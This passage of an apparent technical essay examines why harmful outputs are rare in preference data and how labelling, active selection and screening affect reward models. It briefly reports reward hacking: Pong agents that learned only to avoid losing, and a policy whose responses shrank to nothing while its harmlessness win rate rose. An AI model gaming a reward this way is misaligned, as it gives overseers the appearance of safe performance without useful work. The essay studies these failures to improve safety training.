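The developer still has to find the harmful response among the k. If people read every response to find it, much of the saving disappears, although ranking whole sets does yield more comparisons per response read. Suppose labellers read 20,000 responses, each with a 0.1% chance of being harmful. In sets of two, they produce 10,000 comparisons, of which about 20 are mixed. In sets of ten, full rankings produce 90,000 comparisons, of which about 180 are mixed. But those 180 pairs still contain only about 20 harmful responses, each compared with nine harmless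 ones, so the reward model learns much less from them than it would from 180 separate examples of harm.

### Learning about harm without mixed pairs

Harm comes in degrees, which the mixed-pair count does not capture. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a paper on hate-speech labels, recommends a graduated harm scale instead of a sharp line between hateful and merely offensive posts. On such a scale, comparing two unsafe responses is informative whenever one is worse than the other.

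Random samples rarely pair two harmful responses if all harm is rare. If every response has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance that 100,000 comparisons include at least one such pair is about 1 in 1,000. Random samples are more useful if mild harm is common. If 1% of responses are mildly harmful, nearly 2,000 of the 100,000 comparisons set a mildly harmful response against a harmless one, and the reward model might generalise from these to severe harm. That seems plausible for insults, where severe cases look like stronger versions of mild ones, but much less plausible for instructions to make a poison, which can be as courteous and well organised as a good recipe.

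People can also rate each response on its own. This solves the problem of prompts that always fail, because a labeller can give both responses a low rating, but it doesn't make harmful responses more common. One hundred thousand comparisons cover 200,000 responses, about 20 of them harmful at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, while 100,000 single ratings cover about 10 harmful ones. A single rating may take less time than a comparison, which would narrow the gap. But in the 2017 experiments, people found it harder to give consistent scores than consistent comparisons, and more recent evidence on harm ratings is also discouraging.

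The most serious objection to premise 2 is that reward models generalise. If a reward model represents all harm as one feature, comparisons about harassment will also teach it about extremism, and the calculation with a single penalty is about right. If it represents each kind separately, the developer needs enough mixed pairs for every kind. Bai and colleagues' finding that helpfulness data misled their models about harm doesn't settle which is true, because one kind of harm has more in common with another than with helpfulness. A developer could test this by leaving one category of harm out of the training data and checking whether the reward model still scores refusals above harmful responses in that category. Without such a test, I would not rely on harassment data to teach a reward model about extremism.

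### When people miss rare harm

The calculations above assume that labellers notice harm when they see it. Suppose instead that a labeller flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones. At a base rate of 1 harmful response in 10,000, a sample of 200,000 contains 20 harmful responses. The labeller would flag 18 of them, along with about 2,000 harmless responses, so under 1% of the flagged responses would be harmful. At a base rate of 10%, 91% of the same labeller's flags would be correct.

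A labeller comparing two responses doesn't flag either one, but the same mistakes affect which one they choose. If the 2,000 false alarms are random, they mostly add noise. If they have something in common, such as a mention of knives, the reward model is trained on about a hundred wrongly penalised responses for every correctly penalised one, and it may learn to penalise responses about cooking.

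A labeller's error rates also change with the base rate. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people searching cluttered images for objects missed a far larger share of targets when targets were rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that in later work rarity alone raised miss rates from about 10% to 30–40%. Some of these misses may be hasty key presses, which people can catch if they are allowed to correct their last answer.

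Miss rates of this size would badly distort a harm penalty. If labellers overlook the harm in 40% of mixed pairs and then choose at random, the share choosing the safe response falls from 88% to 73%, and a true penalty of 2 looks like a penalty of 1. If they instead always choose the harmful response in those pairs because it seems more helpful, the share falls to 53% and the estimated penalty nearly disappears.

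Professionals make these errors too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped known cancer cases into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, bringing the share of cases with cancer to about 1%. The radiologists missed a higher share of the cancers than they did in a laboratory test where cancer was common.

Few of these experiments used base rates as low as those of harmful outputs. One exception is Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect*, which analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff interprets this to mean that players responded to how often each item appeared. If labellers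 do the same, they could become good at noticing a frequent harm, such as harassment, and still miss a rarer one, such as extremism.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out how rarity affects target detection. They separated *sensitivity*, which is how well people can tell targets from other items, from the *criterion*, which is how much evidence people need before they report a target. Rarity had no clear effect on sensitivity, but it raised the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations, making people much more reluctant to report a target. Small studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average is probably smaller.

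A stricter criterion for reporting harm may damage comparisons less than it damages yes-or-no labels, because a labeller who must choose between two responses can't report that nothing is wrong. But a labeller who doesn't expect harm may stop reading a long answer before reaching the dangerous step. I expect few misses when a response is plainly a bomb recipe, and many more when the harm is one wrong dose in a page of medical advice.

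### Majority votes and corrections

Developers often collect several labels per item and take the majority. This works only if each labeller is right more often than not. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined how students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

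If each labeller has probability c of being right, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability c³ + 3c²(1 − c). This is lower than c whenever c is below one half. The students averaged 0.489 on cancerous cells, and at that value of c the majority is right with probability of about 0.483, so a developer who paid for more labellers would get slightly worse labels.

Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform. One in five of the unlabelled cells was cancerous. The researchers mixed in labelled cells and, after each of these, told people whether they had classified it correctly. When cancer was as rare among the labelled cells as among the unlabelled ones, people missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells. When half of the labelled cells were cancerous, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

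Some participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no. The researchers corrected these probabilities with the formula

ln(f(x)/(1 − f(x))) = α × ln(x/(1 − x)) + β,

where x is the original probability, f(x) is the corrected one, and α and β come from the cells with known answers. If α and β are both 1, for example, a probability of 30% becomes 54%, which turns a "no" into a "yes".

Correcting each person's answers separately raised misses to about 60% when the known cells included few cancers. But averaging nine people's corrected answers and then correcting the average reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

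The labelling errors also carried over into image classifiers trained on the labels. When labellers gave yes-or-no answers and most of the known cells were healthy, the combined labels missed 28% of cancerous cells, and the classifiers trained on them missed 24%. A reward model could similarly miss most of the harmful behaviour that its labellers miss, although reading text is a very different task from judging cells.

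These remedies are hard to apply to random samples of model outputs. A 3% false-alarm rate is acceptable when 20% of items are positive, but in 200,000 responses with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it produces about 6,000 false alarms for at most 20 real cases. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier set of experiments that tested seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Developers who want to use such methods should first raise the share of harmful responses among those that people label.

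### When the idea of harm widens

Other experiments found the opposite effect, in which people count more things as instances of a category when real instances become rare. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies in which people saw a long series of items and judged whether each belonged to a category. In the first study, participants saw 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some participants, who then began to call purple dots blue. Warning participants that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent the shift, and neither did paying them to be consistent.

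In the study closest to harm labelling, participants read 240 research proposals and decided whether each should go ahead. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

The same thing could happen during safety training. As the policy improves and harmful responses become rarer, labellers may start treating borderline responses as harmful. The reward model would then penalise answers the same labellers had accepted a few months earlier, and the policy would become more cautious than the developer intended. The measured rate of harm would also fall more slowly than the true rate.

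Feedback seems to partly determine whether people miss more cases of a rare category or widen the category. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues had 51 people judge blue and purple dots while the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. When blue was rare, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback after every dot, and more if they got none. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how often they say no and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become stricter.

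Labellers judging harm seldom learn whether each answer was right, so this result suggests that their idea of harm is more likely to widen. But feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the students who missed half of the cancerous cells got no feedback during the main task, though the researchers told them how many cells in each block were cancerous. Caruso and colleagues also describe recent experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which removing feedback stopped people from becoming stricter but didn't reliably make them more lenient. A developer can't safely assume labellers will err in a particular direction, and should check by giving them the same borderline responses at intervals.

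*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), a survey of how people rate online comments, provides some indirect evidence. People who had witnessed toxic content online had 0.78 times the odds of rating a new comment toxic compared with people who hadn't. If others had a 50% chance of calling a comment toxic, they had about a 44% chance. The researchers suggest that they compared new comments with worse ones they had seen, which fits Levari and colleagues' account. People who had themselves been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds of those who hadn't. But the survey didn't vary how often people saw toxic comments, and participants described their experiences after the rating task, which may have influenced their answers.

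### Ratings that change with the wording

Even when harm is common, the same person may rate the same harm differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100. They chose three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning and compared each person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms at 100, and a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown at 0.

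With only three pairs, the 16.7% could easily change with different prompts. A rater might also see a real difference between prompts that the researchers thought equivalent. Still, a 100-point difference between the two reactor requests is hard to justify.

Ordering prompts by harm seems to have been easier. The researchers also examined four pairs in which one prompt was clearly worse. In 7.9% of 392 cases, a person rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points above the other. This gives some support to comparisons over single ratings. However, people rated every prompt separately, so the result doesn't show how they would have chosen between two prompts side by side.

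Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters rated harm about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards leniency among inconsistent raters. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly every dangerous prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore also remove people who sincerely hold a more lenient view. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing these raters would improve a reward model.

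A developer with 18,000 mixed pairs can measure such inconsistency by repeating some of them in different words, and average out the random part. With 20 mixed pairs, a few changes of mind are enough to move the penalty substantially, and there are too few pairs to tell whether the labellers or the responses caused the shift.

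## Selecting comparisons by the reward model's uncertainty

Active selection scores pairs, usually by how uncertain the reward model is about them, and sends the highest-scoring ones to labellers. In tests on language models, it has sometimes beaten random sampling but often has not. It can also miss rare harms, because a reward model that has trained on no examples of a harm can be confidently wrong about it. The pairs that would correct the error then get low uncertainty scores and never reach a labeller.

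### The selection loop

Active selection repeats five steps:

1. The policy generates a large pool of responses, which the developer groups into candidate pairs.
2. The developer scores every candidate with an *acquisition function*, a formula that estimates how useful a label for that pair would be.
3. People label the highest-scoring pairs.
4. The developer retrains the reward model on all the labels collected so far.
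5. The loop starts again with a new pool.

New pools are needed because training changes the policy. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* trained some agents only on comparisons from the start of training. In the video game Pong, these agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so volleys were very long.

Selection can only choose from the pairs in the candidate pool. If people label one candidate in ten, as in the 2017 experiments, a perfect acquisition function can raise the share of mixed pairs among the labelled pairs at most tenfold. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a million candidate pairs contain about 200 mixed pairs. A set of 100,000 labelled pairs could include all 200 at best, compared with about 20 under random sampling.

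The time needed for scoring limits the size of the pool. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for adapting models that handle both text and images, found that scoring was the slowest part of the loop, so it scored only 1,000 randomly chosen candidates per round and labelled the top ten. If those candidates were pairs of responses and 1 in 10,000 responses were harmful, only about one round in five would include a pair with one harmful and one harmless response.

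### Ways to score a pair

The simplest acquisition function is the entropy of the predicted result:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

where p is the predicted probability that people prefer response A. Entropy is highest when p is 0.5, so this rule, *uncertainty sampling*, picks the pairs closest to a coin toss. But the model may predict 50% because people really are evenly divided, or because it has too little data. More labels help only in the latter case.

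An *ensemble* can help to tell these cases apart. The developer trains several reward models that differ in their random starting values or in which comparisons they train on. If K models predict p₁, …, p_K, with average p̄, their disagreement is the variance

(1/K) × Σ (p_k − p̄)².

A related score is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters, which researchers call BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). With an ensemble, a developer can estimate it as

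H(p̄) − (1/K) × Σ H(p_k).

This is the expected reduction in uncertainty about which of the models is right.

The table applies the three scores to some invented pairs of recipes and an ensemble of three models.

| Pair | Predictions | Entropy of the average | Disagreement | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are evenly divided | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| The models have too little data | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
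| One recipe is clearly better | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) says that disagreement is the most common uncertainty score because exact Bayesian methods require a lot of computation for large networks.

A different approach is to choose pairs by their Fisher information, the quantity that measured how much a mixed pair teaches about the harm penalty. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to the last layer of the reward model, which multiplies a list of features φ by a list of weights to produce the score. The information that a set of comparisons contains about those weights is the matrix

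I = Σ p(1 − p) × (φ_A − φ_B)(φ_A − φ_B)ᵀ.

*D-optimal* selection looks for the pairs that make the determinant of this matrix as large as possible, which narrows the range of plausible weights. If v is the difference in features between two responses, labelling that pair adds

ln(1 + p(1 − p) × vᵀI⁻¹v)

to the logarithm of the determinant, where I now comes from the comparisons already labelled. The term vᵀI⁻¹v is large when those comparisons contain little information about the features that separate the two responses. A pair can therefore score highly because its features are unfamiliar, even if the ensemble agrees about the result.

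With most of these scores, taking the top-scoring pairs as a batch can waste labels. A hundred nearly identical pairs may all score highly, but after the first few are labelled, labelling the rest adds almost nothing. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that BALD is optimal for choosing a single label in a single round, but not in general for a batch or several rounds. Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, report that choosing a batch by top scores can sharply reduce performance. Their alternative did better on a variety of classification datasets, but they didn't test it on preference comparisons.

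### From video games to summaries

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) introduced ensemble disagreement to modern RLHF, using a method similar to one from earlier robotics research. The researchers trained three reward models, each on a random sample of the comparisons, and showed people the pairs of video clips on which the models disagreed most. In tests with simulated labels on robotics tasks and Atari games, this method performed worse than choosing pairs at random in some tasks. The researchers called their disagreement score a crude approximation and said they would ideally choose queries by the expected value of the information.

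Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, report that the 2017 method succeeded on about three-quarters of the tasks. They tried a similar method on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. For each label, up to 4,096 in total, they drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one with the best score. Neither uncertainty sampling nor ensemble disagreement did significantly better than random selection. Nor did Thompson sampling, which picks a random ensemble member and then the candidate to which that member gives the highest reward.

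To find out why, they needed the true probabilities behind the labels, so they trained a model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those predictions. The rank correlation between the disagreement among an ensemble's members and the ensemble's actual error was at most 0.36. The members could therefore agree closely on a prediction that was badly wrong.

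Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model, whereas the reward models in the 2017 experiments learned from scratch. This similarity is a serious problem for RLHF, since starting from a pretrained model lets a reward model learn from relatively few comparisons. However, Gleave and Irving's main model had only 417 million parameters, and the correlation rose modestly with size. They also selected from existing pairs of summaries and acknowledge that newly generated pairs might have been more informative.

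### Near-ties or large gaps

Researchers also disagree about which pairs are worth labelling. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, favour near-ties. They want a reward model that picks the right winner in every pair, so they look for pairs where the sign of the score difference is still in doubt. For example, they would rather label a pair with an estimated difference of 0.1 and a margin of error of 0.5 than one with a difference of 3 and a margin of 2, because the second pair's winner is already clear despite the larger margin.

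They propose the score

D − |r(A) − r(B)|,

where D is the margin of error for the difference. The two pairs score −1 and 0.4, so people label the near-tie. A rule that looked only at the margin of error would choose the other pair.

Zhao and Jun prove that this can save many labels. Suppose one of d unrelated pairs has a small true difference ε and the rest have a difference of 1. A method that only reduces the margins of error needs about d/ε² labels, while theirs needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest difference of 0.1, their method needs 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

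They also tested the score on Anthropic's human comparisons, using fixed features from a small language model and averaging over 50 runs. Reward models trained on the comparisons it selected predicted people's choices more accurately than those trained using random selection or four other methods. D-optimal selection did well early and then levelled off, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up.

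Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, recommend pairing responses whose predicted rewards differ widely. For each prompt, they generated responses from 30 language models and used an ensemble to estimate a range for each response's reward. One of their methods, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest gap between the top of one response's range and the bottom of the other's. Another, DRTS, draws rewards at random from the ensemble's estimates and pairs the best response in one draw with the worst in another.

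A language model, not a person, labelled the pairs. The researchers then used each dataset to fine-tune a policy by direct preference optimisation and to train a separate reward model. The table shows how much each improved on benchmarks over the starting model.

| Selection rule | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain pair) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DeltaQwen (always the same strong and weak model) | 0.137 | 0.100 |
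| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. The researchers therefore claim equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the data. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the original dataset.

Direct preference optimisation and reward modelling call for different pairs. Direct preference optimisation makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. If both are excellent, this may push the policy away from a good answer, while a large gap in quality makes the direction of the update clear. A reward model needs varied pairs because it has to rank many kinds of responses, including ones that the policy will produce only later. The clearest example of the difference is DeltaQwen,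 which always pairs the same two models and gave the best policy in the table but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues infer from the strong performance of random pairs that diversity matters more than large gaps for reward modelling.

But this doesn't fully reconcile the two papers, because DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model. The pool may be part of the explanation, since responses from 30 models of very different quality contain many real gaps in quality, whereas two responses from one policy are usually more alike. The uncertainty rule may also have used its labels on hard choices between similar answers. Zhao and Jun leave open how a more accurate reward model affects the final policy. But they found that their reward models usually chose better responses from sets of eight, as judged by two other reward models, though some of the differences were within the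 margin of error.

Neither result provides much evidence about rare harm. The labelling model in *ActiveUltraFeedback* scored truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, with no separate score for harm. Zhao and Jun reported accuracy over all their test comparisons, and that could improve even if the reward model got no better at judging a kind of harm found in only a tiny fraction of them.

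### A direct comparison with random selection

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection on harmlessness data and found no consistent advantage over random selection. They used online direct preference optimisation, in which the policy keeps generating new responses and learning from new labels. Their active method chose the prompts on which the policy's responses were most unpredictable. From these it took the pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy. They describe the method as uncertainty-based, but its choice between pairs is closer to DeltaUCB than to a preference for near-ties.

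The experiments covered four models with up to 7 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used three sets of 10,000 examples, two from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (one on harmlessness, one on helpfulness) and one from UltraFeedback, an instruction-following dataset. The judges were three reward models, DeBERTa (weak), Skywork (strong) and Beaver (specialised in safety), and three versions of GPT-5 (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano). The judge that guided a policy's training also measured its win rate, which is the share of the policy's responses that the judge preferred to the starting model's. Each set-up ran three times.

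On harmlessness, active and random selection each had the higher average win rate in 6 of the 12 combinations of model and judge. Across all three datasets, random selection did better in 17 of 27 combinations. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, random selection had the higher win rate for every model, most clearly for Qwen3-1.7B, at 85% versus 66%.

Win rates can be misleading here. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the win rate rose above 70% while the average response length shrank from 206 characters to zero. Empty responses are harmless but useless, so Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on seven general benchmarks. Active selection sometimes prevented a collapse in this accuracy. The table gives some of the average changes in percentage points.

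| Dataset and judge | Model | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Gemma-2B | −9.6 | −9.4 |

Oh and colleagues emphasise that active selection stabilised Gemma-2B in the harmlessness tests. But it didn't stabilise Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback with the Skywork judge, and Llama-3.2-3B collapsed under active selection in one setting. With three runs each, a single failed run can lower the average this much, so the evidence for a general stabilising effect is weak.

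Each cycle of selection and training also took 181 seconds with active selection, compared with 9 with random selection. This is a strong objection to active selection when a model supplies the labels. It is much weaker when people do, because even if the GPU costs ten dollars an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 48 cents, less than Lambert's estimate for a single human label.

The experiment almost certainly doesn't test rare harm. Oh and colleagues don't say where the harmlessness prompts came from, but the dataset comes from Bai and colleagues' project, in which crowdworkers gathered comparisons about harm by red-teaming. The prompts that Oh and colleagues print fit this origin, with requests for an insult, for someone's home address and for advice on spraying graffiti without getting caught. Harmful responses to such prompts may be common enough for random selection to find plenty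 of mixed pairs. Despite the null result, active selection might therefore still help on ordinary traffic, where random selection finds almost no mixed pairs.

### Harm that the ensemble has never seen

Suppose a developer trains five reward models on comparisons about helpfulness and harassment, but none about poisons. A user asks how to extract a poison from garden plants, and one candidate comparison pairs a refusal with clear instructions. The models have learned that people prefer detailed answers, so they put the probability that people will prefer the instructions at 0.87, 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91. Their disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.0002. For a pair of soup recipes, they predict 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70, a variance of 0.017. This is 85 times as high, so the developer asks people to label the soup pair instead of the poison pair.

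Retraining doesn't fix this, because new labels about soup don't change the models' agreement about poison. Reinforcement learning also makes the poison instructions more likely, since they score about two points higher than the refusal. These mixed pairs become more common in the pool, but labellers never see them.

Whether a rule selects such a pair depends on what the models predict for it.

| Predictions for the poison pair | Disagreement | Near-tie | Large gap |
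|---|---|---|---|
| All confidently prefer the refusal | No | No | Yes |
| All predict about 50% | No | Yes | No |
| Some confidently prefer each response | Yes | Often | Sometimes |
| All confidently prefer the instructions | No | No | Yes |

Choosing comparisons with large gaps in predicted reward can therefore expose the reward model's confident errors to labellers. Labelling these errors produces large corrections. But this method selects confidently correct predictions just as readily, and there may be far more of those.

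It is unclear how often ensembles make this error about harm. Pretraining data includes a great deal about poison, so all five reward models might well be confidently right. But Bai and colleagues' helpfulness-trained models did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, so knowledge from pretraining isn't always enough. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) also found that policies could exploit errors shared by every reward model in an ensemble. They used ensembles as a training signal, not to choose which comparisons to label, but shared errors would defeat both uses.

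One reply is to label some pairs at random, so that every kind of pair could be selected. This does little for rare harm, because random labelling is limited by the same low base rate that active selection was supposed to overcome. If a tenth of 100,000 labels go to random pairs and the base rate of harm is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of mixed pairs is about two. If poison accounts for a tenth of all harm, the chance of getting no mixed pair about poison is 82%.

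Scores that favour unfamiliar features are more promising. Suppose past comparisons contain 100 units of information about courtesy and 1 unit about a feature that marks instructions for making poison. A pair that differs by one unit of courtesy, with a predicted probability of 50%, has a D-optimal score of ln(1 + 0.25/100), or 0.0025. A pair that differs by one unit of the poison feature, with a predicted probability of 89%, has a score of ln(1 + 0.098/1), or 0.093. The poison pair now ranks far higher, although the ensemble agrees about it. Zhao and Jun's score can have the same effect, because unfamiliar features widen the margin of error.

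This depends on the network having a feature that separates poison instructions from other detailed answers. A pretrained model's features may well include one, but fine-tuning on comparisons about other subjects could weaken it. Unfamiliar features also don't always indicate harm, so some labels would go to harmless responses in a rare language or an odd format. Shen and colleagues compared eight scoring methods across two datasets and three language models, and found that D-optimal methods performed best. That supports using feature diversity in general, but they didn't test unseen harms separately.

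Better uncertainty estimates could help too. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, though the members still shared some errors. Gleave and Irving likewise suggest training several language models, but this would take a great deal of compute at the scale of current models. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* uses less compute by sampling many plausible sets of parameters for one network to estimate how much information a label would provide. But if every plausible set fits the existing comparisons by rewarding detail, more samples will repeat the same mistake.

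A few labelled examples of the harm might make the reward models disagree. In the 2017 method, each reward model trains on a sample drawn with replacement, which leaves out any given comparison about 37% of the time. If the data include one comparison about poison, there is a 70% chance that at least one of three models trains on it and at least one doesn't. Their predictions for similar pairs may then differ, and active selection can send more of those pairs to labellers. But a single comparison may change the predictions too little, and Gleave and Irving found no significant benefit from resampling the data in this way. Even if it works, the developer has to get the first example another way.

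## Screening large pools for likely harm

Machine scoring is now so cheap that screening a large pool of outputs before people label any of them can cut the cost of finding each harmful example to less than a tenth. But a screen misses kinds of harm that the scoring model can't detect, and checking the discarded outputs for them takes a great many human labels.

### The screening calculation

Suppose a pool of 1,000,000 outputs contains 100 harmful ones. A screen flags 80% of the harmful outputs (its *recall*) and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. Labellers then receive 80 harmful outputs and about 5,000 harmless ones. About 1.57% of the outputs they receive are harmful, compared with 0.01% of the pool, and the ratio of these two rates, about 157, is the screen's *enrichment*. Labellers read about 64 outputs for each harmful one they find, instead of 10,000.

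The developer can then pair each flagged output with another response to the same prompt. If nearly all of the second responses are harmless, about 80 of the 5,080 comparisons will contain one harmful and one harmless response. The same number of random comparisons would include about one such pair.

When harm is rare, enrichment is roughly the recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.8/0.005 = 160. Reducing false positives therefore helps labellers more than raising recall. Perfect recall would bring the harmful share of flagged outputs to 2%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% at the original recall would bring it to 14%.

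A larger pool contains more harmful outputs but doesn't raise their share of what labellers read. If only 1 output in a million were harmful, a developer could screen 100 million outputs and again find 80 harmful ones, but the screen would also flag about 500,000 harmless ones. A second screen can help if its mistakes differ from the first screen's. For example, if a slower judge kept 90% of the harmful outputs among the original 5,080 and 5% of the harmless ones, labellers would get about 320 outputs, 22% of them harmful.

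Some labels on the false positives are still useful. Many false positives will be harmless responses that resemble harmful ones, such as a crime writer's poisoning scene or a locksmith's safety advice. Comparisons that include them can teach the reward model not to penalise every mention of poison or locks.

### What scoring costs

The third premise of the argument against random sampling was that human labels are scarce relative to outputs. Generating and screening the million outputs costs $20,000, assuming one cent to generate each output and one cent, Lambert's upper figure, for a model to judge it. Human labels at a dollar each add about $5,000. This comes to about $310 for each harmful output found, whereas having people compare random pairs from the same pool would cost about $5,000 for each one.

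Scoring a short text can cost far less than a cent. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) used the openly available model Llama-3.3-70B to pick out comments about immigration from 277,902 German TikTok comments for $6.14, or about $22 per million comments. Half of the comments had 14 words or fewer, so a page-long answer would cost more to score.

Even cheap judgements become expensive when the pool is very large. *LittleLearner* (2026), a project that built a training set limited to primary-school material, estimated that judging a whole collection of educational web pages with a commercial language model would cost about $46 million. The project instead used a model to judge a subset and trained cheaper classifiers on the results. A developer could build a screen for harm in the same way, but the classifier would probably copy some of the larger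 model's mistakes.

### Likely harm or uncertainty

Screening and uncertainty sampling pick different outputs even when they use the same classifier. If the classifier assigns harm probabilities of 0.97, 0.52 and 0.01 to three answers about locks, screening picks the first and uncertainty sampling picks the second.

A screen is also usually separate from the reward model, so it may not have the same blind spots. It could flag the poison instructions that all five reward models in the earlier example confidently preferred to a refusal. A developer might therefore start with outputs that the screen flags and the reward model scores highly, because one of the two must be wrong.

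Selecting likely positives finds more of them, but doesn't always train a better classifier. In *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020) compared this method with uncertainty sampling on 450 kinds of image, each making up 0.1% to 0.2% of a pool of about 640,000. They started with five examples of each kind and labelled up to 2,000 images per kind. Selecting the most likely positives found 74.5% of the examples, compared with 57.2% for uncertainty sampling. But the resulting classifiers had almost the same average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a classifier ranks true cases first. Likely positives scored 0.693 and uncertainty sampling 0.695, compared with 0.436 for random selection.

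In a pool of 10 billion images, classifiers trained on the most likely positives did poorly. Coleman and colleagues suggest this was because the selected images included many near-duplicates. Model outputs could easily have the same problem, since a policy may answer similar requests in nearly the same words. A developer should probably limit how many flagged outputs come from any one prompt or topic.

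A classifier can rank rare cases well even when it gives all of them low probabilities. In *Improving traffic sign recognition by active search*, Jaghouar, Gustafsson and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier with one example of each of 25 rare traffic signs. For each sign, they then labelled the 50 images with the highest predicted probability. The first round found about 22 new examples per sign, while uncertainty sampling and random selection each found fewer than five. For one sign, 16 of the top 20 images were correct, although the classifier gave none of them a probability above 0.1. A cut-off of 0.5 would have discarded these images, so a developer with a weak screen should label the top-ranked outputs instead of setting a fixed cut-off. However, harmful text is often much harder to recognise than traffic signs, which are designed to be easy to tell apart.

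### OpenAI's moderation classifier

The best-documented use of screening for rare harmful text is in OpenAI's work on a content moderation classifier, described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The classifier estimates whether a single text belongs to a category of harm, whereas a reward model learns from comparisons. But its developers also had to deal with harmful examples being rare. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats.

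The researchers repeatedly took a large random sample of traffic, scored it with their latest classifier, and chose texts for labelling through three parallel streams:

- a random stream, which kept some of the data representative of real traffic;
- a likely-harm stream, drawn at random from texts that scored above a threshold in some category;
- an uncertainty stream, made up of texts with scores closest to 0.5.

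They then combined the streams and reweighted the texts to make the selection more varied.

To test this method, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data and ran three rounds of selection. In each round they scored 500,000 texts and labelled about 2,000 of them. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random selection. About 40% of the texts from the combined streams belonged to at least one harmful category, compared with 3.4% of the randomly selected texts. The table gives the share of selected texts in each category.

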